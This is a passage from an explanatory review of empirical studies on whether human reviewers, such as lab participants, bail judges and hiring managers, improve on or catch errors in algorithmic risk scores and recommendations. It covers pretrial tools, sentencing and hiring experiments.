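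To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each prediction had moved from the average unaided answer toward the algorithm's. If people without advice averaged 30 percent and the algorithm said 50 percent, someone who answered 40 percent had moved halfway. The researchers tested five ways of presenting the algorithm on two tasks, for ten combinations in total. People relied more on the algorithm's better predictions in one combination, relied less on them in three, and showed no clear pattern in six.

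Some of this failure was unavoidable, because chance affects whether a defendant misses court or a borrower defaults. But chance doesn't explain why people sometimes relied less on the algorithm when its predictions were better.

Feedback had improved accuracy in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, but here it made people less accurate than those who saw only the algorithm's prediction. After learning the first outcome, many participants began to answer 0 or 100 percent, as if they had to guess what would happen instead of estimating its probability. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by whether a prediction fell on the correct side of 50 percent, so exaggerating it did not change the score. Under Green and Chen's formula, someone who answers 0 percent for a borrower who then defaults scores zero.

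### When a score changes the decision itself

Predicting risk is only part of most decisions. A judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty, and a government lender may want to support people on low incomes. In an earlier experiment with 83 law students, seeing a risk score led to longer sentences for a high-risk defendant and shorter ones for a low-risk defendant. The students might have changed their estimates of the risk or started to give risk more weight.

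*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separated these explanations in an online experiment with 2,140 laypeople, who made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. The experiment compared participants who saw a risk score with those who didn't, at the same level of perceived risk. Suppose two participants both think a defendant has a 40 percent chance of misconduct. If the one who saw a score is more likely to detain the defendant, the score has affected more than the estimate of risk.

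In both settings, seeing risk scores changed how participants weighed risk. In the pretrial setting, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent. The scores made predictions more accurate, but these shifts counteracted the benefit. Researchers who compare decisions with and without an algorithm therefore cannot assume that the reviewer's aims stayed the same.

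### The emergency brake

People often defend human review by arguing that it will at least prevent the worst mistakes. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this claim with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students.

Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a national math test. Each student's profile listed nine facts, including family income and status, favorite subject and educational plans. For each block of five profiles, participants chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected human recommendations that were within two percentiles of the model's. They told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

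The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group in which the recommendation each person chose became their final answer. The other 184 could adjust the recommendation they received, but it sometimes came from the source they had not chosen. Everyone received 5 Swiss francs and could earn up to 15 more if one randomly selected prediction was close to the truth. As in many real decisions, nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

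People who had to accept the recommendation chose the model over the human 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their final answers, but those answers were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without.

Participants changed the recommendation 63 percent of the time, even though it was already filled in on the screen. However, they were no more likely to change it when the error was large. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the others. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average if the error was large and by 11.3 if it was smaller.

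Reviewers can only be a safeguard against large errors if they intervene more often when errors are large than when they are small. Participants here intervened slightly less often. If large errors are the signal to be detected, participants' d′ was about −0.1, which means they had practically no sensitivity to them. Lowering the threshold for intervening would not solve this, because people would also change more of the recommendations that were nearly right. Even if every adjustment to a large error had gone in the right direction, an average change of 9.6 percentiles would have left most of an error of 26 percentiles or more uncorrected.

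The likely reason is that large errors looked ordinary. Suppose a student's profile suggests a rank near the middle and the model recommends one, but the student actually finished near the top. Although the recommendation is badly wrong, a participant who reads the profile carefully will find it reasonable and may leave it alone. Participants were more likely to change recommendations near the middle of the range than very high or very low ones, but an extreme recommendation is not necessarily wrong.

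A reviewer could still catch other kinds of large errors, such as one caused by a misplaced digit in someone's income or one revealed by information the algorithm lacks. The participants had no such clues. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence against policies that give a reviewer the same file as the algorithm and expect them to recognize its worst predictions. Most participants nonetheless wanted human monitoring. Asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always").

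### Would professionals do better?

Judges and loan officers could be better reviewers than these participants because they may have information that the algorithm lacks, have handled many similar cases, and may have to answer for a bad decision. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) adds that participants in such studies only make predictions, while experts make decisions. It still treats laypeople's accuracy as a possible benchmark for experts.

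Private information is the strongest reason to expect a different result, because most of these experiments excluded it by design. Experience is a weaker reason, because practice improves predictions mainly when people find out whether they were right, and a judge who has decided thousands of cases may have learned the outcome of few. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople. Financial professionals were even more prone than laypeople to some biases, such as giving too much weight to possible losses.

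Professionals may also trust their own judgment more than laypeople do. Sele and Chugunova suggest that their participants may have followed the recommendations more closely than experts would have, making their final answers more accurate. An expert without useful private information could then do worse than a student by making larger changes to the recommendations.

In the advice experiments from 2019 to 2024, people mostly saw a number or a short label from a statistical model or an invented system. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, which might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

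Professionals can respond quite differently, as one field experiment shows. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

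Unlike the laypeople in the planted-error experiments, these officers were hardly swayed by the particular answer they saw. They also had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of the university's priorities, none of which the models used. But their resistance to the algorithm's influence doesn't show that they spotted its errors. Officers who ignored the scores entirely would have produced the same result, and selective admissions has no agreed right answer to check their decisions against.

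## Do judges improve on pretrial risk recommendations?

Bail decisions are a better test of professional judgment than university admissions because court records show whether a released defendant returned to court and avoided rearrest.

### From criminal record to recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides what should happen to the person until the case ends. The judge can release the person on a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail, or order detention. A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new offense if released.

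Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most of these tools rely on traditional statistics, not machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Dane County uses, draws on nine factors. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from past cases, and it uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It produces a six-level score for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A separate formula combines these with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. Defendants with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

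The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool assigns each defendant up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, then converts each total into a score from 1 to 6. The lowest scores lead to a recommendation of release without conditions (25 percent of cases), and middle scores to release with check-ins by phone (11 percent) or in person (48 percent). A new-arrest score of 6 always leads to a recommendation to detain (16 percent).

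Judges receive the scores in a short report that also contains facts the tool does not use. One defendant scored 4 for risk of a new arrest and 5 for risk of missing court, so the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins. According to the report, the defendant was homeless, faced a charge of endangering children, showed signs of mental illness, and was already on pretrial release for similar charges. A pretrial services officer had recommended a harsher decision.

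Pretrial risk tools leave many errors for a judge to catch. If one defendant would commit misconduct and another would not, random scoring would give the first the higher score half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the tools' rates ranged from 64 to 73 percent.

### How much better could the decisions be?

The case for giving judges such tools rests largely on the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. In the simulation, the city could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent at the judges' own detention rate, or detained up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

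Much of the potential gain came from cases in which judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Judges tended to be too lenient with defendants who had a long record of missed court dates but were arrested for a minor offense such as shoplifting, and too harsh with defendants who had no record but faced a serious charge.

A judge might have reasons for such decisions that the researchers could not see. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Ashesh Rambachan (2024) therefore looked for choices that no private information could justify. Suppose 40 percent of the people a judge releases from one group commit misconduct. The same judge detains people from another group, though the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25 percent of them would have committed misconduct if released. If the groups differ only in facts that matter for predicting risk, no single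 standard of acceptable risk can explain both decisions. Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes of this kind. The true share could be much higher, because the test counts only judges whose mistakes are unambiguous.

Both studies compare judges' decisions with data that the judges did not see in that form. They show that judges rank defendants poorly, but not whether judges would use a better ranking if they were given one.

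### Sixty-two judges with a risk tool

Angelova and colleagues (Review of Economic Studies, 2025) studied judges who already had a risk assessment tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, typically for less than five minutes, and the judge rarely asked questions. So the judges had more information than the tool used, but most of it was on paper.

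The recommendations influenced judges. At the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points. Judges still departed from the recommendation in 18 percent of cases, in both directions.

Judges did not make all of these overrides independently. In 31 percent of the cases where a judge detained someone against the tool's advice, a pretrial services officer had recommended departing from the tool. Of the defendants who went free despite a recommendation to detain, 82 percent did so on monetary bail. The study counts defendants by whether they actually got out, so some of these releases may be cases where the judge set bail expecting that the defendant could not pay it.

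The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been if the judges had followed the tool and released the same share of defendants. Following the tool in this way would have prevented about 300 offenses a year. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 10 percent did better.

The researchers also compared the judges with a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. They estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than the lottery, which means that many judges detained people who were safer than those they released. About 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that 14.7 percent would have done so if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that about 9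 percent of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released.

That estimate is fragile because detained defendants are only a sixth of the total, so a small error in the 14.7 percent figure causes a large error in their rate. When the researchers replaced their straight line with a more flexible curve, the figure for all defendants fell to 13.5 percent. That would put the rate among detained people at about 2 percent, which is implausibly low for a group that judges chose to detain. The comparison with the tool is more reliable because it depends less on defendants whom almost every judge detained.

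The robustness checks bear this out:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| More flexible line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time of the shift | 97% | 41% |
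| White defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |

In every version, at least three-quarters of the judges do worse than the tool. The finding that most judges do worse than a lottery is much less certain, because the share who do ranges from 20 to 92 percent across versions.

A better algorithm would have widened the gap. The researchers built a machine-learning model from the same facts the tool used. It reduced misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points on average and outperformed 95 percent of judges.

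Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate than it did under the judges. But their figures imply that about 170 more defendants a year would have committed misconduct, because about 1,950 more would have been free. Whether so large a reduction in detention justifies the additional misconduct is a question of values that comparing predictive skill cannot settle.

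### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others, a pattern that luck alone would not produce. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's early record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's, the judge's later rate averaged 0.69 points above the tool's.

The researchers divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool. The stronger group contained everyone else, including some who probably did not beat the tool, and heard about a fifth of the cases. On average, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. These averages probably exaggerate the gap a little, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then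 compared.

The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, party registration, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. But the researchers tested many characteristics, and this result was no longer statistically significant when they considered all of them together.

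The stronger and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the tool, then estimated the outcomes if judges had consistently followed their group's model. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered must have helped, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

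For the weaker group, only 0.7 of the 3.5 extra points came from predictable misuse of the facts in the tool. Adding recorded private information, such as the defendant's address and the officer's comments, raised this to 1.0. The other 2.5 points came from departures the model could not predict. Much of the weaker judges' problem was therefore noise, and they would have done better by applying their own imperfect habits consistently.

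Some mistakes did follow a pattern. With the risk score held constant, an out-of-state address reduced the chance of release by 9 percentage points among weaker judges and 3 among stronger ones, although it was a weak predictor of misconduct. Weaker judges were also less cautious than stronger ones about violent charges involving adults and about aggravating factors in the officer's report, which did predict misconduct.

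The weaker judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while stronger judges hardly changed. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker group's release rate was about 12 points lower in the second shift after such a case.

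This was probably not a sensible response to new information. Most of the extra detentions were of defendants the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among released defendants barely fell. Release rates soon returned to normal. Across all judges, the release rate had dropped 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The difference between stronger and weaker judges is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

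In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how important 19 factors were in their decisions about whether to require monetary bail. Stronger and weaker judges gave similar weight to the factors the tool uses, but stronger judges were more likely to emphasize mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less likely to emphasize race and gender. The survey is small and relies on judges' accounts of their own reasoning, though court records are consistent with it in one respect. Weaker judges required monetary bail about 10 percentage points more often than stronger judges for defendants with the same score. The report judges received did not include what a defendant could afford, so they could easily detain someone they meant to release.

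The stronger judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges' results may partly reflect better choices of release conditions, and not only better predictions of who was dangerous. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations. It also does not identify most of the private information that helped these judges, because adding the recorded items to the imitation of their decisions improved it only modestly, and the estimate was imprecise.

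### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County experiment also included decisions made without the tool. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) wrote in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the trial ran for two and a half years and supplied the PSA in half of the eligible cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses interim data from 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled.

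The following table combines the results with and without the recommendation.

| PSA recommends | Judge decides | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature release | Signature release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature release | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature release | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

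Showing judges the recommendation reduced their disagreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, from just over 30 percent of cases. That effect is modest compared with the one in Kentucky, where Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

Both kinds of disagreement became less common, so the overall use of cash bail barely changed. The judge required it in 25.2 percent of cases without the recommendation and 25.6 percent with it. The PSA seems to have changed which people had to post bail.

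These changes did not make the decisions more accurate. The researchers found no statistically significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, each examined separately. They also looked for signs that the judge had become better at overriding the PSA when it was wrong, and found none.

The PSA alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, far more often than the judge required it, and many of these people would have behaved well without it. The result was clearest for violent crime, which the table helps to explain. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge granted signature release to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 people whom the PSA would have released. Because of selective labels, we can't observe how those 89 would have behaved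 without cash bail.

Even if the judge was wrong about all 89, the judge would still have made fewer errors than the PSA if less than about 27 percent of the other 195 committed misconduct. Only about 5 percent of all arrestees in the trial had a new violent offense, so the judge almost certainly made fewer errors about violence. The comparison is less clear for missed court dates (about 18 percent) and new offenses of any kind (25 percent), because those rates are much closer to 27 percent and the 195 people had higher risk scores than average.

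The violence result is also less impressive than it sounds. The PSA recommends cash bail partly to prevent missed court dates and nonviolent crimes, but this comparison counts every cash bail recommendation as an error unless the person would have been violent. By the same measure, a judge who never required cash bail would almost certainly have scored better than both the actual judge and the PSA.

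For the other outcomes, how the judge compares with the PSA depends on how the errors are weighted. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the PSA only if needless cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as harmful as releasing someone who then missed court. For violent crime, the judge was better even if needless bail counted only 0.35 times as much as a harmful release. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

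They also calculated when showing the recommendation would be most useful. The best rule they found was to show the PSA only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. This would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

The researchers asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the facts the PSA uses. It also required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The researchers prompted it to weigh the risk of unnecessary detention against the risk of misconduct, but gave no standard for how much risk was too much. The result is weak evidence about today's much more capable models, or even about how well Llama 3 could rank defendants with a better threshold.

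### Why do the results differ?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, while the judge in Dane County did better. Override rates do not explain the difference, because they were very similar. When shown the recommendation, the Dane County judge overrode 48 percent of recommendations for cash bail and 11 percent of those for signature release. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

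A more likely reason is the difference in thresholds. Angelova and colleagues gave the tool the same release rate as each judge, so a judge could outperform the tool only by ranking defendants better. The Dane County study compared the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were much harsher. A judge who ranked defendants no better than the PSA could still have made fewer errors by requiring cash bail less often. The county might get the same benefit by keeping the PSA's scores and raising the threshold for recommending cash bail.

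Counting both kinds of error equally also favors leniency. If a defendant has a 30 percent chance of misconduct, release is wrong 30 percent of the time and detention 70 percent. A judge who weighs the errors equally should therefore detain only defendants who are more likely than not to commit misconduct, and few are that risky. Even among defendants whom judges released against the mid-Atlantic tool's recommendation, only 29 percent committed misconduct.

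We can apply the equal-weight measure to the mid-Atlantic city as well, using the estimates of Angelova and colleagues to fill in the missing outcomes:

| Who decides | Harmful releases | Needless detentions | Share of all cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | About 5,000 | About 5,900 | 29% |
| The city's tool | About 4,400 | About 4,700 | 24% |
| Nobody (everyone is released) | About 5,600 | 0 | 15% |

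The tool still outperforms the judges, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole conflict. In this city the tool recommended detaining about as many people as the judges detained, so neither could do better just by being more lenient. But releasing everyone does better than either. Someone who thinks detention is sometimes justified at a 30 percent risk cannot accept equal weights, and should not treat the Dane County result as proof that the judge was better.

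The tools and the decisions also differ. The mid-Atlantic city tuned its tool to local defendants and updated it several times. The tool performed almost as well as a machine-learning model built from the same facts. The PSA recommends cash bail or signature release, but an arrestee who pays bail can go home, and one given signature release may stay in jail because of an immigration hold.

The Dane County study describes the same judge working with and without the PSA, although the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. Either way, the study reports one combined result and does not show how much judges differ. In the mid-Atlantic city, a study of a single judge could have found one who beat the tool or one who did far worse, and Dane County's judge may likewise be unusually good.

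The findings are more consistent on whether judges use the tools well. In Dane County, the PSA did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who had a useful tool failed to match its performance. Neither result is evidence that judges generally know when to follow a recommendation and when to reject it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly concluded from the wider literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

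### Leniency toward young defendants in Virginia

Judges sometimes depart from a risk tool for reasons that have little to do with prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores as an aid. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that repeat offending declined, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

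Judges systematically gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their risk scores suggested. These overrides look like serious errors if the only aim is to prevent crime, because young people are especially likely to reoffend. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they regard young people as less responsible for their actions. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old and still think the younger person deserves a shorter sentence.

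Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could not legally use this reasoning, and most of them still did worse than the tool when the researchers looked at younger and older defendants separately. For sentencing, though, Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have exaggerated how often judges mispredict risk. Judges' refusal to punish people for being young also limits what a better algorithm could achieve. Age was one of the most important factors in Virginia's risk score, so judges who refused gave up much of the crime reduction it could have offered.

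## Do hiring managers choose better than the algorithm?

A judge may depart from a risk score out of mercy, but managers who fill call-center or data-entry jobs have less reason to knowingly pick the weaker candidate. If they hire against a test's advice, they presumably expect a better employee. Hoffman and colleagues could check whether they got one, using the 15 firms' records on about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers who had the test results.

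### What the test added

Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and responses to work situations. The company that supplied it had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to find the most predictive questions. The company rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Of the workers who left during the study, half did so within 99 days, although training took several weeks. On average, workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

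The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare people hired in the same month at locations with and without it. They matched hires by month because later hires had less time to build up tenure before the data ended, and they adjusted for how long workers at each location usually stayed. The test lengthened tenure by about 25 percent when the researchers included people who were still employed, and by about 14 percent when they counted only completed jobs. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), which summarizes an earlier draft, put the gain at about 15 percent. These estimates would be too high if firms had improved pay or training when they introduced the test. The testing company knew of no such changes but conceded that it might not have heard of them all.

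Managers kept the final say throughout, so this is the gain from giving them a recommendation. It does not show whether their overrides increased or reduced that gain.

### Managers who made many exceptions

On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made, an exception being a case where they hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain what a high rate might mean. A manager values an applicant at

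U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared interest or a mistaken impression from the interview. The weight k measures the manager's bias. The manager has only a rough idea of a. Both a well-informed manager and a biased one will often hire against the test, so a high exception rate proves nothing by itself. But if k is zero, more exceptions should mean better hires.

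However, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 percent less time. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than a firm whose managers were all at the 90th. The test also lengthened tenure less where managers overruled it more, by about 25 percent at a location with an average exception rate but only about 9 percent at one a standard deviation above average.

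Declined job offers probably do not explain this result, because it held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Those pools supplied 84 percent of hires.

The researchers also looked at individual exceptions, using applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 percent longer than that yellow, which could easily be chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 percent longer than that red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 percent longer. (The earlier draft had put the three figures at 8, 24 and 17 percent.) Hiring a yellow ahead of a green may therefore have done little harm, while the evidence of harm is clearer for hiring a red. But the manager picked these applicants on a second look, so they may have been better than the passed-over applicants who never got a job.

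Managers who made more exceptions did not make up for their hires' shorter tenure by choosing faster workers, judging by output per hour at the six firms that recorded it. Each standard deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with a slightly negative estimated change in output, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 1 percent of the average.

Some of the exceptions may still have been good choices. Suppose two managers each hire 100 people from similar pools. The first hires 10 lower-rated applicants who each stay 20 days longer than the greens they displaced. The second makes 10 equally good exceptions, but also hires 30 lower-rated applicants out of misplaced enthusiasm, and each of these leaves 15 days sooner than the green they displaced would have. Average tenure rises by 2 days for the first manager's hires and falls by 2.5 days for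 the second's. The manager who made more exceptions did worse, as a researcher would correctly find, but banning exceptions would reduce the average tenure of the first manager's hires. Capping the number of exceptions might work better than a ban, and Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel that identifies conditions under which a cap is the best policy.

These managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. The jobs were simple and involved no teamwork, so interviewers' impressions may be more useful in other kinds of work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on scientific grants in which reviewers' judgments contained information about a proposal's quality that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked.

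### Resume screeners and software engineers

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied hiring for software engineering, a more skilled job, and could observe what happened to candidates whom people would have rejected. A large company trained an algorithm on its past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 percent. A random half of these got an interview automatically. The company's experienced screeners assessed the other half without knowing that the algorithm had approved them, and the interviewers did not know how any candidate had been selected.

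The screeners sent about half of their group to interview and rejected about 30 percent, while the rest withdrew. In the automatic group, the matching 30 percent also got interviews, so any extra offers in that group must have gone to people whom the screeners would have rejected. With 400 candidates in each group, there were about 120 extra interviews. Cowgill estimated that 37 percent of these extra candidates passed, which implies about 44 extra offers. The extra candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved.

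The screeners had not seen the algorithm's recommendation, so those rejections were not quite overrides. But Cowgill also had screeners review the automatic group, after telling them that the algorithm had recommended each candidate. Excluding withdrawals, the screeners agreed with the algorithm in 85 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent when they judged blind. The company interviewed these candidates whatever the screeners thought, so Cowgill could check the disagreements against the results without a selective labels problem. The screeners' ratings predicted who would pass, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score, which suggests that the disagreements contained no useful private information.

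The finding that the ratings had any predictive value is hard to reconcile with the results for the blind group, where the rejected candidates did better than the approved ones. Chance may explain this, since there were so few candidates, and the 2020 draft gives no figures for several of its comparisons. The test of informed screeners also covers only the top 2 percent of applicants by the algorithm's ranking, so it cannot show whether they would approve good candidates whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

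The screeners were also at a disadvantage because they had only the resumes that the algorithm used. The managers in Hoffman's study had extra information from interviews, but those who overruled the test most often still made worse hires.

Recruiters who defer to an algorithm, as the informed screeners did, may become less attentive. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Deference could also pass on racial bias in an algorithm's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 participants recommendations with this kind of bias built in.

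### When AI conducts or scores the interview

Newer systems can interview applicants as well as read their resumes. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied one made by the recruitment company micro1, where two of the researchers work. The system talks with a candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, then rates each skill the job requires. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report, and others saw only the resume and a keyword-based resume score. Each group shortlisted from its own random share of the applicants, and a hiring manager who did not know about the report interviewed the finalists.

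Among finalists whose recruiters had seen the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of the others. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could be far smaller than 17 percentage points. Recruiters with the report picked people whose resume scores were almost 6 points lower on average, but 48 percent of their finalists had at least mid-level ratings in every tested skill, compared with 23 percent in the other group. They departed further from the resume algorithm's ranking and chose better because the report gave them good evidence that the resume score did not contain. That evidence came from another algorithm, though, not from their own impressions. Nobody tested whether the recruiters improved on the AI's ratings or whether simply shortlisting the highest-rated candidates would have worked as well.

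The second experiment by Aka and colleagues only compares two hiring pipelines. Of 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job, most had to take an AI interview and the rest went through conventional screening. Finalists from the AI pipeline passed 20 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant without adjustment for the candidates' characteristics. Three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored those applicants. The result therefore combines the effect of the report with the effect of losing less motivated applicants.

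In *Voice AI in Firms*, a much larger trial that also compares pipelines, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to human or AI interviewers, and human recruiters made the hiring decision either way. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. An earlier version of the paper also reports 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still employed after 30 days. The last two increases are almost equal, so the gain came from hiring more people, who were about as likely to stay as those hired after human interviews. The AI collected information but made no recommendations, so recruiters had none to override. Professionals can still misjudge such a system in advance. According to Chicago Booth, most of the recruiters surveyed had predicted that AI would do no better than people.

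In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced their marks for the later ones. Because neither evaluator saw the other's scores, the study does not show which of the AI's scores recruiters would have overruled. Recruiters could still improve on the AI's predictions if they noticed things it missed. Cowgill found no sign of that among resume screeners, but Avery and colleagues did not set out to test it.

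### Would a different score have changed the decision?

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues did not need an agreed right answer, because it measured how much an applicant's chance of admission changes when officers see the higher of two plausible scores instead of the lower:

sensitivity = P(admitted, higher score shown) − P(admitted, lower score shown).

The researchers chose at random between two models, trained on slightly different sets of past admissions, because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of these when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.4 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently as the models' disagreement widened. But the data are also compatible with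 an effect of up to about 1.1 points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter because admission was so rare. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, so officers had little reason to defer to it.

What such a result says about error correction becomes clearer if we imagine a yes-or-no decision that does have a right answer, with one score pointing to it and the other away from it. A reviewer who sees the right recommendation decides correctly with probability 1 − f, and one who sees the wrong recommendation does so with probability h. Sensitivity is the difference between the two:

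sensitivity = 1 − f − h.

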